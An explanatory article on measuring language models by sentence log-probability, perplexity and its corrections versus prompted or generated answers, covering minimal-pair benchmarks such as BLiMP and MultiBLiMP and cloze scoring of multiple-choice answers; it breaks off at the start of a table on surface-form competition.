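# Sentence Log-Probability and Generated Answers as Measures of Language Models, and Why API-Only Models Cannot Be Scored the First Way

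## What a language model outputs and two ways to test it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their replies by adding one such piece after another. Researchers can test whether a model has learned something, such as a rule of English grammar, in two ways. They can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one, or they can ask it which of the two is correct and grade its reply.

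### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains why whole words would make a poor unit. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces to show where a word ends. In any language, collecting more text also keeps turning up new words, which would be missing from a fixed vocabulary of whole words. Using parts of words solves this problem because a new word can nearly always be built from fragments already in the vocabulary.

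The splits come from statistics about letter sequences and can be uneven. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) uses a family of small research models for which *admire* is one token and *admires* is two. *Is* and *are* each take one token, so they are convenient to compare.

For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and sum to 1. In symbols, where u(w) is the logit of token w:

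P(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution. In a later chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example where the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.5. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

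The formula gives every token a probability above zero, so even an ungrammatical continuation has some probability. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit for *all* is 0.3 higher than the logit for *the*, so *all* is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

### From a distribution to text

To generate text, software picks one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. If the first pick is *all*, the next distribution is for the token that follows "So long and thanks for all", and in the textbook's example *the* has a probability of 0.77.

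There are several ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It produces the same output every time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the output tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, like rolling a loaded die. Plain sampling has the opposite trouble: each of the odd tokens at the bottom of the distribution is very improbable, but there are so many of them that one comes up fairly often and derails the sentence. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, and so sharpens or flattens the distribution. For the four-token example, Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities:

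| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As the temperature falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so testers who want repeatable answers often set it to zero.

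The model can also run on text that somebody else has written. At each position in a sentence, it outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and one can look up the probability of the token that actually comes next. Training does this on real text, takes the negative logarithm of each of these probabilities, and adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make the average smaller. Scoring a sentence uses the same calculation but leaves the parameters unchanged.

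### Why the probabilities appear as logarithms

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Because these factors are below 1, the product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. In their chapter on n-gram models (an older and much simpler kind of language model), Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compute the probability of "I want English food" from a small collection of restaurant queries. The factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and, for the end of the sentence, 0.68, which multiply to 0.000031. For a thousand tokens with an unremarkable probability of 0.1 each, the product would be 10 to the power −1000. A computer's ordinary number format would round this to zero, so long texts would all get the same score.

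Logarithms avoid this because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The natural logarithms of the five factors above add up to about −10.4, and those for the thousand-token text add up to about −2,303, which is still a manageable number. Taking logarithms also keeps probabilities in the same order, because the larger of two probabilities always has the larger logarithm. Log-probabilities are negative or zero, so the one closer to zero belongs to the more probable text. The sum of the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens is its sentence log-probability.

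### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into a post-trained model, the kind most people have used.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model and a post-trained model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, says in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both outputs contain the right name, but the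 base model's is plausible web page text rather than an answer.

Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of requests with good responses. Preference fine-tuning pushes the model toward the kinds of response that people rate more highly. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers use it to train the models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All three methods change the weights and therefore the logits. A post-trained model still has a next-token distribution that gives a sentence a probability, but developers have shaped that distribution to produce good replies as well as to predict text.

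### The keys to the cabinet

Consider two sentences:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

Linguists call this a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, only one of which is acceptable. The subject is *keys*, so the verb has to be *are*, but the singular noun *cabinet* sits between them. Such nouns mislead people too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) recounts experiments, published by Bock and Miller in 1991, in which speakers given the opening "the key to the cabinets" often continued with *are* instead of *is*. The intervening noun is called an attractor, and the error is called agreement attraction.

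An easier pair, "The keys are" against "The keys is", would let a model succeed by matching the verb to the nearest noun, since that noun is the subject. Michaelov and Arnett found models using shortcuts like this. They followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training and compared, at each stage, the log-probabilities of *is* and *are* after different openings. At first the models favoured *is* almost everywhere because it is the more common word. Then they began to match the verb to the noun right before it. Accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply when that noun was plural, whether or not it was the subject, but not when it was singular, as in *the keys to the cabinet*. Performance on all the arrangements improved only after that. A model that gets *are* here has at least done more than favour the frequent verb or match the nearest noun. Still, one pair is weak evidence,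 since random guessing would get it right half the time, and testers normally use hundreds.

### The two tests

In the first test, probability scoring, the tester supplies both sentences and checks which one has the higher probability under the model. The sentences share their first five words, so their probabilities are the same up to *cabinet* and can first differ at the verb. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives *are* a probability of 0.20 at that point and *is* a probability of 0.05. Then *are* is four times as probable, and the correct sentence scores higher unless the remaining words reverse the difference. The other 0.75 belongs to tokens such as *were* or *that* and doesn't affect the comparison. The model can therefore pass even if *were* is the most probable token and greedy decoding would never produce *are* here.

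In the second test, the tester asks the model a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used wordings such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", followed by the two numbered candidates and a request to respond with 1 or 2. The model's response is a prompted answer. If the model writes the response out and a person or a program then grades the text, it is also a generated answer. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the next token instead of letting the model write. The result is still a prompted answer, but obtaining it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

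The two tests can give different results, even though both depend on the model's next-token distributions, because the contexts differ. In probability scoring, the context is the sentence itself. In the second test, it is a question about the sentence, often preceded by a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a chatbot's provider usually places before the user's text. Hu and Levy illustrate the difference with the opening "The keys to the cabinet", given first on its own and then inside a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed this task perfectly would have the same distribution over the next word in both cases, but nothing guarantees that a given model does.

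The two tests also require different access to the model. Probability scoring requires the probabilities of particular tokens the tester chose, which ordinary output does not contain. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are*, the tester cannot tell whether the probability of *are* was 0.2 or 0.9, or what the probability of *is* was. Grading generated answers requires only text, which anyone with a chat window can collect. But the model has to answer questions, which a base model may not do. Lambert observes that evaluators mostly use log-probabilities during pretraining and graded answers after post-training.

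### Open-weight and API-only models

Whether a tester can get token probabilities depends on how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contrasts such releases with fully proprietary systems. A tester who runs the model can read every logit and compute the probability of any sentence. An API-only model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders reach it through an application programming interface (API), which accepts text and returns what the provider chooses to send. The provider always sends the generated text, but usually not the probability of each token in a sentence the tester wrote.

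Open-weight models are no longer a weak substitute for proprietary ones. The current leader among them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes on its Kimi blog as a "3T-class" model (around three trillion parameters). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The most advanced models are still proprietary, and measurements on Kimi do not measure them.

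The choice between the tests matters because they can give different results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared sentence probabilities with prompted answers on 21 open-weight models. Most of the models scored well on both tests, but the two methods agreed only weakly about individual sentence pairs. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison on most leading commercial models, because outsiders can run only the prompted test.

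## Log-probability and perplexity of a sentence

Probability scoring rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a sentence into one factor per token. For a sentence s with tokens w₁ to wₙ:

P(s) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language. In logarithms, the product becomes the sentence log-probability:

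LP(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Most minimal-pair tests use this sum directly. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a set of minimal pairs built from common, rare and very rare words, reports both accuracy and the margin, which is the LP of the good sentence minus the LP of the bad one.

The negative log-probability of a token is its surprisal: close to 0 for a token the model was almost certain of, and large for an unexpected one. Dividing the sentence's total surprisal by the number of tokens gives the mean, and raising e to the power of that mean gives the perplexity:

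PPL(s) = exp(−LP(s) / n) = P(s)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is therefore the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as stated in *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025), which traces the measure to a 1977 paper by Jelinek and colleagues. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes it as an effective branching factor. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means that the model assigned higher probabilities to the tokens on average.

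### One pass over the text

To score a sentence, software splits it into tokens and feeds them all to the model at once. The model's design prevents any position from using later tokens, so a single run yields every factor in the product. Generating a hundred-token text, by contrast, takes a hundred runs. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the distribution after *cabinet* gives the probability of *are*, and the distribution after *are* gives the probability of *on*. Nothing is sampled, so temperature has no effect.

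The distribution after the final token usually goes unused, so the product has no factor for the end of the text. It is therefore the probability that a text begins with this sentence. Pimentel and Meister (2024) call this a prefix probability in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model gives the five tokens of sentence A these probabilities. All the figures are invented.

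| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −3.91 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −4.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −6.91 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.001, and its logarithm is −6.91. The mean surprisal is 6.91 / 5 = 1.38, so the perplexity is e^1.38, or 3.98.

Sentence B has eight tokens and a total log-probability of −8.0. Its probability is about 0.00034, a third of A's, but its mean surprisal is 1, so its perplexity is 2.72. A has the higher log-probability but B has the lower perplexity, so which sentence scores better depends on the measure used.

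Total log-probability and perplexity can rank two sentences differently only when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so total log-probability favours short sentences. Perplexity removes that penalty by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, so ranking by perplexity is a decision about how to treat length. Linguists like pairs such as *is* and *are* partly because the two rankings always agree when the token counts match. Sentences with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens, as a pair with *admire* and *admires* would in Michaelov and Arnett's models.

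### Correcting for length and word frequency

Researchers use several other scores. In the formulas below, n, c and b are the numbers of tokens, characters and bytes in the sentence. A byte is a unit of computer storage; in the usual encoding an English letter takes one byte and many other characters take two or three. LPᵤ(s) is the sentence's log-probability under a unigram model, in which each token's probability is its overall frequency, regardless of context.

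| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Total | LP(s) | nothing |
| Per token | LP(s) / n | number of tokens |
| Per character | LP(s) / c | length as written |
| Per byte | LP(s) / b | length as stored |
| PenLP | LP(s) / ((5 + n) / (5 + 1))^α | number of tokens, in part |
| SLOR | (LP(s) − LPᵤ(s)) / n | number of tokens and word frequency |

Suppose also that A has 30 characters and fairly rare words, with LPᵤ = −45, while B has 32 characters and more common words, with LPᵤ = −52.

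| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −6.91 | −8.00 | A |
| Per token | −1.38 | −1.00 | B |
| Per character | −0.230 | −0.250 | A |
| PenLP, α = 0.8 | −4.59 | −4.31 | B |
| SLOR | 7.62 | 5.50 | A |

When a tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first, and these nearly certain tokens raise the per-token average. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this because their count doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits words. *CxMP* (2026), another minimal-pair benchmark, divides by the number of tokens, while White and Arase use the total log-probability for their main results. The widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness offers two accuracy figures for multiple-choice questions. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026), one picks the option with the highest total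 log-probability and the other picks the option with the highest log-probability per character.

PenLP falls between the total and the mean. When α is 0, it equals the total, and the length correction grows as α rises. For the two invented sentences, the top-ranked one changes from A to B at an α of about 0.56, so the ranking depends on the α the tester chooses.

A sentence can have a low probability because its words are rare, even if they are in good order. SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) corrects for this by subtracting each token's log-frequency. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. France is more common in most training text, so its sentence will probably score higher without the correction. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*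 that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between a token and the text before it, which is how much the context raises the token's log-probability above its baseline.

White and Arase found that the log-probability per word of grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 on average across their base models between the most and least common vocabulary. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between their common-word and very-rare-word sets, because the two sentences in a pair contain similarly rare words and most of the penalty cancels. Frequency correction therefore matters most when the candidates use different words.

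SLOR needs estimates of token frequency, ideally from the model's training data, split by the model's tokenizer. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) could do this because it trained its own models. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-2 and Llama 3, so they counted tokens in a million items from a public web corpus. They also tested subtracting the unigram log-probability without dividing by length, and a cruder version that adds the logarithm of the vocabulary size for every token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the cruder version adds 10.8 per token, so sentence A would get 47.2 and B 78.6, and longer sentences would nearly always score higher.

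No formula has proved best for every model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts experiments that used these scores to predict people's acceptability ratings. SLOR worked best with recurrent networks, an older type of neural network, and PenLP worked best with early versions of the transformer, the design used in today's language models.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

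Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a model splits the sentence into. Suppose a second model also gives sentence A a probability of 0.001 but splits it into seven tokens instead of five. Its perplexity is 0.001^(−1/7), or 2.68, against 3.98 for the first model, so it looks much better even though both models give the sentence the same probability.

The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte divides the total surprisal by the number of bytes and uses logarithms to base 2. As *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, it can also be calculated from the mean surprisal per token:

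bits per byte = −LP(s) / (b × ln 2) = (n / b) × (mean surprisal / ln 2)

If sentence A has 30 bytes, both models get 0.33 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) uses an equivalent figure, byte-level perplexity, which is the ordinary perplexity raised to the power 1/(bytes per token). Here it is 1.26 for both models.

*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) shows how far perplexity and bits per character can diverge. It compares a small model using a standard tokenizer with one using a new tokenizer. On the validation text, perplexity fell 13.2%, from 312.78 to 271.47, but bits per character improved by only 1.0%. Most of the difference arises because perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal per token, which fell by only about 2.5%. The new tokenizer also produced about 1.5% more tokens per character, which canceled more than half of that 2.5% drop.

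Bits per byte fairly compares how compactly each model and tokenizer together encode a text, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the tokenizer's. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models still differ in bits per byte, because a tokenizer that stores common strings as single tokens encodes common text in fewer bits. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens had the lowest bits per byte.

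A model with better bits per byte is not necessarily better at grammar. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models built from the same 24-layer network with 85 different tokenizers, using results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English minimal pairs. The correlation between a model's bits per byte on the grammatical sentences and its accuracy was 0.02. Accuracy on minimal pairs needs no conversion between tokenizers because it only involves comparing scores from the same model.

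Per-byte scores are also comparable only on the same text, so they can't be used to compare languages. Khmer characters typically take three bytes, so the same total surprisal is smaller per byte in Khmer than in English. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) recommends comparing total surprisal on translations of the same sentences instead. In its tests of models trained on ten languages, total surprisal did not correlate significantly with the number of tokens, characters or bytes, while averaged scores depended strongly on which unit they were averaged over.

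### Implementation choices that change the score

**The start-of-text token.** The first word of a sentence has no earlier word to predict it from, so many models put a special token at the start of every text. The distribution after that token gives the first word's probability. Without one, scoring has to begin at the second token. For sentence A, that would drop the factor of 0.1, raising the log-probability to −4.61 and lowering the perplexity to 3.16. If the sentences in a pair differ in their first word, skipping that word would also remove part of the contrast being tested.

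Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models use a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. The researchers scored 1,024 passages of up to 64 tokens with and without the start token. Leaving it out raised the mean surprisal of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.66 to 2.79, and so raised its perplexity from about 14.3 to 16.3. For Mistral 7B, the mean surprisal fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. A tester has to check whether each model's software adds the token by default, especially when comparing scores between models.

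**Leading spaces.** Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the front of the second word, so the end of a word isn't marked until the next token begins with a space. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits *matron* into *mat* and *ron*, so the calculated probability of *matron* can never exceed that of *mat*, although *matron* makes far more sense here. The penalty for *mat* is instead applied to the next word, *in*, which gets a lower probability because the model gives *ron* a high probability after *mat*.

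Oh and Schuler move the space back to the word it ends. Pimentel and Meister independently derived the same correction:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts next | text including the word) / P(a new word starts next | text before the word)

The correction barely affects the score of a whole sentence, because the adjustments to neighbouring words cancel and leave only a factor for the final space. It can matter a good deal for the score of a single word.

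A tokenizer normally splits a string in one fixed way, but other sequences of tokens spell the same string. In Pimentel and Meister's example, a tokenizer might split *probability* into *prob* and *ability* even though its vocabulary also contains the individual letters. The softmax gives each of these sequences some probability, so the exact probability of the string is the sum of their probabilities. Standard scoring counts only the tokenizer's own split, so it slightly underestimates the total.

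A tester can score the whole sentence or only the critical word, which in the cabinet example is *are* or *is*. With the invented probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 used earlier, the margin between the two verbs is log 0.20 − log 0.05 = 1.39. Scoring the whole sentence adds the log-probabilities of *on the table* after each verb. If those totaled −6.0 after *are* and −5.5 after *is*, the margin would shrink to 0.89. Scoring one word isolates the grammatical contrast, but some pairs differ in more than one place. White and Arase pair "A supergirl imagines some widower deceives himself" with a version that swaps the two noun phrases. For that pair, a tester must either score the whole sentence or compare the probability of *himself* in the two contexts.

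A shared beginning adds the same log-probability to both candidates' totals, so it doesn't change which total is higher, but it can change which per-token average is higher. Suppose two candidates follow the same five tokens, which total −2.5. The first candidate is a single token at −3, and the second is two tokens totalling −5. Averaged over the candidate's tokens alone, the second scores higher (−2.5 against −3). Averaged over all the tokens, the first scores higher (−0.92 against −1.07). *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov et al., 2021) leaves the shared beginning out of the average.

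**Text around the sentence.** Post-trained chat models normally receive text inside a chat template, a fixed format with markers showing who is speaking. A tester can score a sentence with or without this template, and the probabilities will differ. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well the scores of Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ranking under both conditions. The template made the margins of two post-trained models much larger, but either way, post-trained models matched the ranking better than base models did. White and Arase instead put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." before every candidate sentence. Both sentences in a comparison need the same context.

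The same model can return slightly different probabilities for the same text, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of the calculations can vary with the hardware and with how the software groups its work. In January 2022, two requests to OpenAI's davinci model gave total log-probabilities of −18.074 and −18.086 for the same ten-token continuation. One of the requests also asked for the probabilities of the prompt. A difference of 0.012 doesn't matter when the log-probabilities of two sentences differ by 1.39, but it could reverse the ranking of two sentences that are almost tied.

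### Models that predict from both sides

The chain rule suits models that read from left to right. Masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to fill in a hidden token using the words on both sides of it. They have no distribution for "the next token given the earlier ones", so the sum above is not available. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, score such models with a pseudo-log-likelihood:

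PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other tokens in s)

The software makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. A five-token sentence takes five runs of the model, which can happen in parallel. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, negating the result, and taking the exponential gives a pseudo-perplexity. Like ordinary perplexity, it is comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

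The pseudo-log-likelihood differs from the log of the sentence's probability because it predicts each token from all the others, while the chain rule uses only the tokens before it. When two tokens strongly suggest each other, each raises the other's score, so their connection counts twice. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this badly inflates the scores of words with several tokens. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*, and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, even where the word itself would be surprising.

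Their correction hides the target piece and the later pieces of the same word, so the model predicts the word's pieces from left to right while using the rest of the sentence as context. On BLiMP it raised the accuracy of four BERT and RoBERTa models by between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. Hiding every piece of the word did no better than the original method, and for three of the models it did worse.

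## Ranking candidate sentences and candidate answers

In a minimal-pair test, a model gets credit for a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right:

accuracy = (number of pairs where LP(good) > LP(bad)) / (number of pairs)

A pair won by a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one won by a margin of 10. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore also report the average margin in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a benchmark described below.

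Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. On 1,000 pairs, guessing scores between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty, so an accuracy of 60% is well above chance. Small sets are much less reliable. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) provides 4,199 pairs in Russian but only six in Indonesian, where one pair changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

Accuracy can also fall far below 50%. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites scores as low as 17% on Japanese sentences with long-range dependencies. A score that low means the model ranks the wrong sentence higher fairly consistently. For example, a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 0% on pairs built like *the keys to the cabinet*.

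### From English verbs to 101 languages

Linzen and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2016, for English subject-verb agreement. As Jumelet and colleagues recount, Linzen's team took sentences from Wikipedia, changed the number of the verb, and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms after the same opening words. The models of the time did badly when the verb was far from its subject or attractors came between them. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen generated sentences from a formal grammar, which let them build harder cases. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences rather than of single verbs. Güven and colleagues credit that work with making the forced choice between two probabilities the standard test of syntax.

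*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to much more of English grammar. Its 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 sentence pairs, cover 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and software filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. One pair contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself". Another contrasts "No boy knew fewer than six guys" with "No boy knew at most six guys".

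An earlier dataset, CoLA, labelled single sentences as acceptable or not. No agreed probability threshold separates the two, so researchers first had to train a classifier on CoLA's labels. They then couldn't tell how much of the result came from the language model and how much from the classifier's training. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences requires no threshold or extra training, provided the pair is matched for things like length and word frequency.

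To check their labels, Warstadt and colleagues took a sample of pairs from every paradigm and had 20 people judge each pair. The majority agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model they tested, scored 81.5%. A model that used only the previous four words scored 61.2%.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's template-generated sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This addresses the complaint about plausibility but not the one about variety, since a high score on a template may not carry over to sentences built differently.

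Warstadt and colleagues also compared whole-sentence scores with scores for the critical word alone. The two methods gave similar results when averaged over many paradigms, but sometimes differed on particular phenomena. The Transformer-XL model did much worse on subject-verb agreement when scored on the whole sentence, which suggests that the words after the verb often reversed a correct preference.

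MultiBLiMP covers fewer phenomena in far more languages: 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. Jumelet and colleagues built it automatically from two public resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and UniMorph lists the forms of words with their grammatical features. The procedure has four steps:

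1. Software finds sentences in which a noun is the subject of a suitable verb.
2. It checks that the language really requires agreement, by counting how often subjects and verbs match in the annotated text. In Dutch, when a plural subject comes first, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *oğlanlar yürüyor* are both correct ways to say that the boys are walking. The software discards conditions in which agreement is significantly rarer than 90%.
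3. It replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs per condition, favouring unusual words, unusual distances between subject and verb, and less common arrangements of attractors. This step reduced 1.4 million pairs to the final set.

The second step matters most for the decision rule. Without it, a model would lose credit for preferring the singular Turkish verb, which is both correct and more common. Jumelet and colleagues score whole sentences because some languages put the verb before the subject. In those sentences, a left-to-right model assigns the verb's probability before it has processed the subject, so the mismatch affects only the probability of later words.

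Researchers are still extending the method. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) covers Romanian, including the use of the word *pe* to mark certain direct objects, which has no English equivalent. BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages for words such as *anymore* and *ever*, which normally need a negation or a question. Many of its pairs differ in length. For example, removing the negation from "She does not drink milk anymore" leaves "She drinks milk anymore". Total log-probability would give the shorter, ungrammatical sentence an advantage, so Güven and colleagues compare perplexities instead. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests known as HELM, also uses log-probability per token for BLiMP, whereas Warstadt and colleagues use the total, so two published BLiMP scores for the same model can differ.

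### Scoring the answers to a question

The same method works on multiple-choice questions. The tester appends each candidate answer to the question, computes the answer's log-probability given the question, and takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's choice. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₘ:

score(a) = log P(a | q) = Σ log P(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Ranking candidates this way is called cloze scoring, after the exercises in which students fill in a missing word. In one item from COPA, a test of cause and effect, the text is "The bar closed because" and the candidates are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". On items with four candidates, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

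In cloze scoring, the software scores each candidate separately, so the model never processes the options together and an option such as "all of the above" makes little sense. A tester can instead list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, but the result is a prompted answer. Lambert notes that a letter is much easier to predict than an answer of several tokens.

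Papers that use cloze scoring differ in which tokens they count. Lin and colleagues used or considered five versions for their multilingual model XGLM:

| Score | Use in the XGLM experiments |
|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | considered |
| Mean over all tokens | considered |
| Mean, leaving out the candidates' shared beginning | all multilingual tasks and four of the eight English ones |
| Log-probability of the candidates' shared ending | WinoGrande |
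| Answer's probability divided by its probability after "Answer: " | ARC and OpenBookQA |

They chose the version for the multilingual tasks by its accuracy on development data, and otherwise followed the choices made for GPT-3. Some of the variety comes from the candidate's position. In their test of whether one sentence follows from another, the candidates *Yes*, *No* and *Also* appear between the two sentences, as in "The boys are asleep, right? No, the boys are playing." Scoring only the word *No* would ignore how well the second sentence fits after it, so the score includes that sentence too.

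WinoGrande items have a blank in the middle, as in the invented example "The parcel did not fit in the bag because the ___ was too small". The tester fills the blank with *parcel* or *bag* and compares the probability of "was too small" after each. The scored words are the same for both candidates, and only the context changes. A rare candidate is at no direct disadvantage, because its own probability isn't part of the score.

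### Surface-form competition

Scoring the candidates' own words can make an answer's wording matter more than its meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are *coffee cup*, *whirlpool bath*, *cup* and *puddle*. Only *whirlpool bath* is sensible, but a model that can answer the question correctly will give most of its probability to *bathtub*, which isn't an option. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, so the probability given to *bathtub* is unavailable to *whirlpool bath*, and *puddle* can score higher. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the right answer is spelled "U.S. of A."

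*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the total probability of all wordings of each option, minus the probability of the listed wording, summed over the options. This is hard to measure because nobody can list every synonym. But competition can't have changed the result if the total probability of all unlisted wordings and other answers is smaller than the gap between the top two options, because the winner would stay ahead even if all of that probability belonged to the runner-up.

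Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing by the answer's probability without the question:

corrected score(a) = P(a | q) / P(a | neutral text)

The neutral text is a short phrase that suits the task, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, so the correction resembles SLOR, with the model's own probability in a neutral context in place of word frequencies. Here is the bath question with invented probabilities:

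| Answer | Given the question | Given neutral text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
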